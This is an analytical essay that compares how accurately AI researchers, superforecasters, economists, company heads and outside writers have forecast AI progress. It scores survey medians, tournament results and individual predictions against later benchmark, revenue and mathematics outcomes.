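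Confidence is a separate matter, and here the record is poor. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. If they meant that each of the 100 innovations had a 90% chance, and 45 came about, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Muehlhauser allows that they may have meant something weaker, and points out that nobody asked other informed people in 1967 to judge the same list, so there is no telling whether 45% was good or bad. (Kahn was a nuclear strategist, so this is overconfidence in a professional futurist and not in a builder.)

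Only some of the collections cover expertise. In Mullins's, forecasts that relied on expert opinion were right 16% of the time, and forecasts that extended numerical trends were right 48% of the time. This gap doesn't show that expert opinion in general is worse than a trend line, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single study from 1964, and some of that study's predictions were very odd. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, when they had been using the bazooka since 1942.

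The same collection contains a little evidence in favour of builders. Two of the 16 documents came from NASA, which was forecasting its own field. Mullins's figures add up to 34 correct forecasts out of 65 for NASA, or 52%, compared with about a third for the other documents. Some of the difference may be due to method, since the better of the two NASA reports used numerical trends. Unlike the other forecasters, NASA could also make some of its forecasts come true by carrying out its own plans. The others were often forecasting the economy, the hardest subject in the collection, on which only 18% of forecasts were right.

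Wise comes closest to testing the question directly. Among his American forecasters from 1890 to 1940, general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of a technology were also significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as one would expect if social effects are harder to foresee than capabilities. People whose predictions get into print are already a select group, which may hide some of the value of expertise, and these forecasters had less data and fewer methods than engineers have now. Still, half a century of predictions did not show the large advantage that should have appeared if knowing how to build a technology made people much better at foreseeing its consequences.

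None of these collections would have counted the failure to foresee that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, because they grade only the forecasts people made, and nobody in 1930 made one about the ozone layer. A builder who made ten correct forecasts about refrigerators and none about the ozone layer would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study and of the whole field, because failing to predict an important technology can be just as serious as predicting one that never arrives.

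## Group forecasts of AI progress, scored against what happened

Over the past decade, researchers have asked AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast AI progress, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Builders and other people sometimes answered the same questions, which allows a fair comparison between them. Older collections of predictions seldom allow this because the two groups rarely answered the same questions. Most of the AI questions are about capability, where builders should have their largest advantage.

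### What published AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It invites everyone it can reach who recently published at certain leading AI conferences, and pays them to take part. Its *FAQ* explains that the invitation describes the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about the dangers will not be especially likely to reply. For the best-known question, a random group of respondents estimates the year by which there is a 50% chance that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another random group estimates when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

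| Round | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the sample sizes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the dates for the first three rounds. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year but published them only in September 2026, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

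The forecast date for every task came 19 years closer in eight years. It moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. If researchers' technical knowledge had enabled them to foresee what the next generation of systems would do, more of that change should have come before the public could try one.

In 2016, the researchers also seem to have been too hopeful about particular tasks, even though they expected human-level AI to take most of a lifetime. Of 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts asked about that year, the expected date had moved later for 15 by 2023.

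In the 2024 survey, the dates in the last two columns are 56 years apart. This is odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. One difference is that people asked about occupations consider four particular jobs first, including surgeon and truck driver, which may bring the difficulties to mind. The answers also depend on the question's format. In 2023, experienced AI researchers who had to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who had to give the chance for certain fixed years put it 34 years away.

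Nobody can score a forecast for 2042 yet, but AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones, and one of them came much earlier than forecast. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 2024 respondents' median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem was about 2054. The question was about problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that solves one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

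A 50% chance by 2054 leaves some chance of an early success, so the early date does not refute the forecast outright. To get a rough idea of how surprised the researchers should have been, suppose they thought the problem equally likely to fall in any year it was still open. A 50% chance over 30 years then implies this chance over the 1.75 years from December 2024 to September 2026:

$$1 - 0.5^{\,1.75/30} \approx 0.04$$

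The real figure would be lower than 4% if respondents expected AI to become more able over time, and higher if a minority expected quick success. Either way, most of them clearly did not foresee it. In the earlier rounds, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem.

These results reflect the views of the wider field more than those of builders at the leading companies. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to the 2024 round and analysed 1,580 replies, after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. Researchers can also work on problems such as image recognition without considering the future of AI, and in 2023 only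 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential, which would make the forecasts overestimate the speed of progress. Even so, AI advanced much faster in mathematics than the surveys predicted.

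### The 2022 tournament

AI Impacts surveyed only AI researchers, so its surveys cannot show whether anyone else would have done better. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more useful for that. From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about what AI could do. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

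| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought the actual results were unlikely, but the experts gave them a probability of about 25%, compared with about 10% from the superforecasters.

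The four results are closer to one observation than to four, because faster progress in language models raised all of them at once. If they had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did, which would be strong evidence that the experts knew more. The table mainly shows that superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, and that progress was faster than either group expected.

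The experts' advantage disappeared when all 38 questions were counted together. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

The climate technology questions suggest one reason. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both cases, the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time it made them less accurate. If the experts had real insight into which technologies would advance quickly, they should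 have been more optimistic than the superforecasters about AI and less optimistic about hydrogen.

Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would rank at about the 3rd percentile of participants. The superforecasters beat the public by about as much as the experts did, so technical knowledge cannot be the only way to gain that lead. Effort may explain part of the gap, since the participants had signed up for a months-long tournament.

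Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The questions somewhat favored these rules, because many were about rare disasters that did not happen or figures that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. On these questions, a government would have gained far more accuracy by pooling its advisers' forecasts than by choosing experts over superforecasters.

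The tournament's organisers had also hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whom to believe about human extinction. According to Grace and colleagues, the tournament's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. But accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on any of the long-run risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

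More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked a standing panel questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, prominent economists and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared with the experts', which the AI Impacts surveys do not allow.

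In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to solve or "substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Every category of expert gave similar answers, as did the superforecasters and the public. About a year after the survey closed, AI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes.

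The 10% may not have been a forecast of capability alone, so everybody's forecasts may have been less wrong than they look. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, which rules out a prize for Navier–Stokes before September 2028. The only Millennium prize awarded so far took more than seven years. Many of the panel members who gave low probabilities argued that these rules made official recognition by 2027 almost impossible, however good AI became. For example, a forecaster who saw a 40% chance of a proof by 2027, but only a 25% chance that anyone would officially recognise it in time, would answer 10% (0.4 × 0.25) while being fairly optimistic about AI.

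If the question turns on the proof, a 10% forecast for 2027 earns a Brier score of 0.81, which is very poor. If it turns on the prize, the same forecast earns 0.01, which is excellent. Panel members also disagreed about "substantially assist". Some counted any real speeding-up of human work, while others noticed that the contribution had to be one that was probably impossible without AI. (This last dispute matters less for a problem that AI solved itself.)

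All the groups gave nearly the same forecast, so the outcome will not favour any of them. Their written reasons varied more than the group medians. People with high forecasts often cited a remark in January 2025 by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems. A sceptic cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. One mathematician on the panel made a sensible argument that supported the wrong conclusion: olympiad problems take gifted teenagers an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

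The results of the panel's benchmark forecasts are less open to dispute. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. A commenter on the report noted that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a forecast of 14% amounted to about two. With so few problems, the exact score depends a good deal on luck, but the forecast was clearly too low.

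The experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Their median forecast was a score of 75% by 2030, and the public's was 50%. Todd puts the actual score at 94% in September 2026, so the experts' forecast was at least 19 points too low and the public's at least 44, with more than three years still to go.

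Here the experts did have an advantage over the public, in mathematics and other areas. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. To check whether this was because members of the public were careless, Murphy and colleagues compared people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who had not. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other. General forecasting skill did not close the gap, which makes it more likely that the experts' advantage came from knowing about AI.

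A faulty starting figure made the forecasts of AI use hard to judge. The panel members saw an estimate that generative AI assisted with 2% of American working hours in late 2024, which was later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Todd says most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. They seem to have underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth, since they expected the share to double and, on the revised figures, it rose by about 40%.

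### Computer scientists and economists on the same questions

Murphy and colleagues also found that differences among the experts, who included computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, were small and rarely statistically significant. No other survey here comes as close to comparing people who build AI with other able people who follow the subject.

Computer scientists and economists gave nearly the same forecasts on the panel's questions, so we already know that the two groups' medians will be about equally accurate, whatever happens by 2030 or 2040.

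The comparison could have been too small to detect a modest advantage. The round with the question about the Millennium problems had 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. With about 60 people in each of two groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation between the groups' averages, and will usually miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The industry group may also include people who do no technical work.

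The survey's design narrows the gap further. Everybody receives the same background material, including recent figures for whatever they have to forecast, so computer scientists lose the advantage of already knowing the latest benchmark scores. The economists on the panel are also atypical, since people who agree to answer questions about AI every month are likely to read about it. Still, the comparison shows that the technical knowledge useful for these forecasts is mostly the kind an interested economist can pick up by reading. Anything else computer scientists learn by building the systems had no visible effect on their answers.

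Superforecasters seem to have learned from published results too. In 2022 they expected much slower progress than the experts did. By the spring of 2026 they no longer did on several important questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). One question used the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it can complete at a given success rate. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

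The same people forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

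Panels of AI experts can disagree widely with each other. Experts in this survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and their median date, if that happens, was 2050. The definition covered only non-physical work and did not require AI to beat people at all of it. AI Impacts' respondents had given 2042 for the much harder milestone of beating people at every task, even though they answered more than a year earlier, when AI was weaker.

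### A survey of enthusiasts

Forecasters did best in a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran at the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the respondents' predictions for 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. Half the respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. AI Impacts surveyed published researchers at about the same time and got a date 12 years later, so the forecast depended on which group of AI people was surveyed.

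| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
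| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were impressive. Two were almost exact, and respondents overestimated progress on one of the others, so they did not always guess too low. But the survey's timing helped the FrontierMath forecast a lot. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (AI Digest, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025), and during that period OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025 was already out of date by the end of 2024.

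The announcement of o3 worked almost like an experiment. The same kind of people answered the same question before and after it, and the news changed their answers a lot. OpenAI staff who saw the o3 results early could have made the better, post-announcement forecast before equally skilled engineers elsewhere.

Forecasts about use and social effects were worse. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, while public concern about technology was less than a third of its median forecast. Some of the error on revenue came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the correct year-end figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which is far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI suggests that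 respondents had worse data to extrapolate from for these questions than for benchmarks.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently and 30% for weapons such as biological ones. All three ratings went up, giving the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Many people had doubted that AI could give novices real help with biological weapons. Some had also expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report higher risks, so they were partly forecasting the company's conduct.

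Epoch AI then compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy didn't show whose long-term forecasts were right, and people who agree on next year's benchmark scores can still disagree completely about how much those scores matter.

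### How much technical knowledge helped

In October 2026, Todd compared how several groups had done over the previous 18 months. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only by a little. (The scenario *AI 2027* was too fast as well, with numerical measures moving at about 75% of its pace on the preliminary July figure that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, give.)

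This is roughly the order one would expect if foresight about AI increased with closeness to the technology. But the more accurate groups are also the more optimistic about AI, and 18 months of very rapid progress will make optimists' forecasts look good whatever their reasons. Todd's comparison is also informal. He picked the forecasts himself, including several on which he had done well.

Todd's account of his own mistakes is more informative than the ranking. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also assumed that benchmark scores rose by a fixed number of points, when their growth was closer to multiplicative. If a model's score has doubled from 2% to 4%, an equal step from 10% would take it to 20%, whereas adding two points gives only 12%. Understanding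 either mistake does not require experience building neural networks. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both. For instance, he predicted that METR's time horizon would reach about six hours by the end of 2026, when most of the panel expected about three.

People with technical knowledge of AI, or who at least followed the field closely, clearly forecast better than people who knew little about it. On FrontierMath, the experts' error was less than half the public's. Their advantage over other able people was much smaller and did not appear in every comparison. In 2022, experts gave two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters to the AI results that occurred, but they were no more accurate across the full set of questions, and on several measures superforecasters had caught up by 2026. Computer scientists on the panel were not measurably more accurate than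 economists. The surveys offer almost no evidence on whether the *best* builders foresee more than ordinary ones. Grace and colleagues report that seniority made little difference to researchers' views on extremely bad outcomes, but nobody can score those views.

The engineers training the most advanced models may still foresee much more than the experts in these surveys, since AI Impacts reaches few of them and the panel mixes them with other people from industry.

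There is little to compare yet on social effects. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. In Murphy and colleagues' study, the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expects 10%. That difference is large enough for the 2030 result to show which group was more accurate.

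## Track records of individual builders, company heads and outsiders

Surveys of AI researchers provide little information about the views of the very best builders, but three of these builders have made theirs public. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep neural networks, and they disagree about whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. People who think builders deserve no special trust often base their argument on this disagreement.

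### What the disagreement proves

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun know about as much about neural networks as anyone alive, but they disagree substantially about where AI leads. That knowledge is therefore not enough to foresee AI's consequences, and finding out who is best at building AI can't settle whether to fear it.

A two-to-one split among three builders is only weak evidence that building skill doesn't help with foresight. Suppose each builder independently has the same chance *p* of being right on a yes-or-no question. The chance that they split two against one is 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is 75% if they are guessing (*p* = 0.5) and 48% if each has an 80% chance of being right. A split is therefore only about one and a half times as likely among people who are guessing as among very good forecasters.

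A reader might then decide to side with the majority. In this model, that is no better than trusting a single builder:

$$P(\text{majority right} \mid \text{split}) = \frac{p^2(1-p)}{p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2} = p$$

If each builder is right 80% of the time, the two who agree are also right 80% of the time, because the dissenter's opinion offsets one of theirs. The majority may be less reliable than that, because Hinton and Bengio have known each other's thinking for decades. If one persuaded the other, their agreement counts for little more than one opinion against LeCun's.

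The three also disagree about a question that builders get no practice in answering, since nobody has seen how often technologies like AI end in disaster. Their disagreement is weak evidence of how well builders can make shorter-term predictions, such as what next year's models will be able to do. LeCun and Hinton have both made such predictions, and some can now be checked.

### Two predictions by Turing Award winners

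In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. He believed that no text explains something so obvious, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. By 2023 OpenAI's models could answer such questions. Their training data may have included discussions of LeCun's example, but they could also handle variations on it. LeCun could reply that answering correctly in words is different from understanding, though that would make his claim much harder to test.

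He offered a more general argument in talks in 2023. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that models of this type could not become reliable without a major redesign. His algebra is right, but he wrongly assumed that a model never recovers from a mistake. Newer models reason at great length and often notice and correct an error partway through. AI could hardly have found a proof of the Navier–Stokes result if its errors had accumulated.

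This was a forecast about capability, the layer where builders should do best, from a man who had helped to invent the field. LeCun's skill gave him a precise argument for the wrong conclusion. (His view that human-level AI is about a decade away is still open.)

Hinton's best-known mistake was in the opposite direction. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, counts this as a miss. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, an increase of 17.3%, and there is still a shortage. In one projection, the number grows by about another 26% by 2055.

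Hinton had added that it might take ten years, but that period has also passed. He predicted both that software would read scans better than doctors and that hospitals would need no new radiologists. By 2021 software could match specialists at certain tasks, such as finding breast cancer on mammograms, but it could not read every kind of scan, so his prediction about capability was too early. His prediction about employment would probably have failed even with better software, because radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for a diagnosis.

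In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton has now admitted his job forecast was wrong. American doctors train for five years after medical school to become radiologists. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped around 2021, during the shortage.

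### What company heads promised

The heads of AI companies often make predictions, and newspapers report them as expert opinion. These executives differ a good deal in how much they have built. Dario Amodei of Anthropic led research on language models at OpenAI before he ran a company, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI are known mainly as founders and investors.

Many of their statements are impossible to score. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman writing in February 2025 that systems pointing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) were "coming into view", and Amodei saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Neither statement could turn out false. Fortune reports that many researchers regard such talk as marketing that helps to justify enormous investments. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2025 that AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Axios' *AI's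 promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) criticises technology leaders for promising great advances within a few years ever since ChatGPT arrived. The criticism is fair of such forecasts in general, but the period Hassabis gave has not yet ended.

Other predictions have dates and can be checked. The table includes two that are still open.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
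|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Agents arrived, without a broad effect on output |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
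| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed for software in general |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's presidency | January 2029 | Open |

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports Musk's forecast and the two that are still unresolved. Musk was also "100%" sure that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. If he is wrong, that forecast will receive the worst possible Brier score.

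Altman's forecast is harder to grade because he wrote "may". AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed. A smaller website, Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), gives it four out of ten and calls it early rather than wrong, because agents existed and some companies were using them. Altman's Brier score was a respectable 0.09 if "may" meant a 30% chance, but 0.64 if it meant 80%.

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and according to Intelligibberish he kept repeating the prediction until October. By then he said it had already come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Google, which had every reason to use AI heavily, said that autumn that AI generated nearly half of its code. So the forecast was roughly right for Amodei's own company but wrong for the industry. Insiders can easily make this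 mistake because the people they see every day are the technology's most advanced users. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

### Slightly early or mostly wrong?

AI Forecast Ledger found in September 2026 that only one of five settled forecasts had come true, and it was made by the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. All three forecasts by company heads had failed, as had Hinton's. A month later Todd judged that company heads had been too optimistic by "only a little". The two verdicts differ mostly because they rest on different ways of grading.

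The ledger counts a forecast as wrong if the event hasn't happened by the deadline, so a six-month forecast that comes true in the seventh month scores the same as one that never comes true. Todd considers how late the event was, which makes the same forecast nearly right. He suggests that a reader who had taken company heads' six-month forecasts to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd's rule is lenient, though. An event that takes 18 months instead of six is only a year late, but it has taken three times as long as forecast, and a five-year forecast that slipped by the same factor would be ten years late.

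The ledger is also meant to record the loudest predictions, which are often the boldest and so probably fail more often than a typical forecast by the same person. Five predictions is also a very small sample. A forecaster with an even chance of being right each time would get at most one of the five right about 19% of the time.

Its one hit was Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind model reached that standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. But a yes-or-no verdict leaves out how likely he thought this was. When the bet's terms became public in 2022, his probability was only "at least 16%". His opponent, Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped to develop methods for training language models at OpenAI, gave it 8%. Both thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky, who had built less, was closer. At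 16%, his Brier score is 0.71, better than Christiano's 0.85.

Finally, the two graders assessed different kinds of forecasts. Todd mostly compared forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue. Of the misses in the ledger, only Musk's was purely about capability, while the others also concerned how people would work once they had the technology. Company heads may well have been nearly right about what AI would be able to do but much too early about what employers would do with it.

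Company heads also tend to err in the direction that suits them, since a chief executive who is raising money gains from promising quick results. But Todd's comparison gives a reason not to dismiss their forecasts. Although company heads had the strongest motive to exaggerate, their forecasts over those 18 months were closer to what happened than those of people with less at stake. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's success in mathematics. When he predicted it in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

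### A story written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo made one of the most accurate forecasts of the AI boom without having built any of the technology. He told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that he had gone from graduate school to a job at AI Impacts. In August 2021, before he worked at OpenAI and more than a year before ChatGPT was released, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of where AI might go.

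*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out every claim about the years 2022 to 2024 that was clear enough to check:

| Year in the story | Correct | Partly correct or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading and relied largely on intuition, so the totals are rough. Even so, more than half the claims were entirely correct, though the writer had offered the story only as one plausible course of events. Accuracy fell as the claims reached further ahead, from 78% fully correct for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

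Some of Kokotajlo's correct claims were specific. He wrote that by 2023 companies would earn enough to recover the cost of training their models within about a year. He put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, close to later estimates. He also expected developers to stop competing mainly on size and start letting models write "notes to self" before answering. Developers now call this chain of thought, and most leading models reason this way.

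In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo how he had made his predictions. Kokotajlo said he had started with existing technology, asked what the obvious next step would be, and repeated the question for each year. He had also extended trends in model size collected by another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right. His method required knowing the field well, but not training a neural network. Builders may have foreseen as much without writing it down, since people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic told him at the time that his essay seemed about right.

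His forecasts about politics and culture were much worse. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and heavy AI censorship, and thought that political and religious groups would withdraw into separate versions of the internet. He told Collier that he "basically missed" on propaganda, which appeared on a smaller scale than he had feared. He is unsure how much smaller, because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. He also did not foresee that many technology companies would stop trying to moderate political speech, which removed a reason for their opponents to leave.

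He was wrong about some physical and technical matters too. He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but they were late. He expected AI to learn to act in the world partly by playing the board game Diplomacy, but developers trained their agents on mathematics, programming and web research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as in the story.

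Kokotajlo's record is remarkable, but it may have drawn attention because it turned out well. Other people also wrote down their expectations in 2021, and hardly anyone has graded the ones that turned out badly. Cotra's forecast is a useful comparison, since she was also an outsider and worked from the same trends. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her 2020 report with foreseeing that more computing power would drive the boom. But her central date for AGI was in the 2050s, about twenty years too late by the article's current estimate. According to the article, her guesses about how much computing power AGI would need have held up well. Her date was too late because effective computing power, which also counts gains from more efficient methods, grew faster than she had assumed.

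### Grading *AI 2027*

By 2025 Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and written a second scenario with four others (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* described AI companies automating their own research during 2027 and soon reaching superhuman systems. The group included a blogger, a computer science student and Eli Lifland, the top-ranked forecaster on a leaderboard run by the think tank RAND. Two had worked on AI safety research. The group drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but they thought the events would more likely than not come later.

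In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of each measure with the predicted pace. On average, progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so ten months of progress in the scenario were taking about 15 months in reality. A preliminary update in July raised the average to about 75%. The figure depends on how they average. When they counted each prediction separately instead of grouping them by type, the February mean was 75% and the median 84%.

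The average also hides large differences. The scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, and the gap has since widened. According to Todd, the scenario gave the leading company revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

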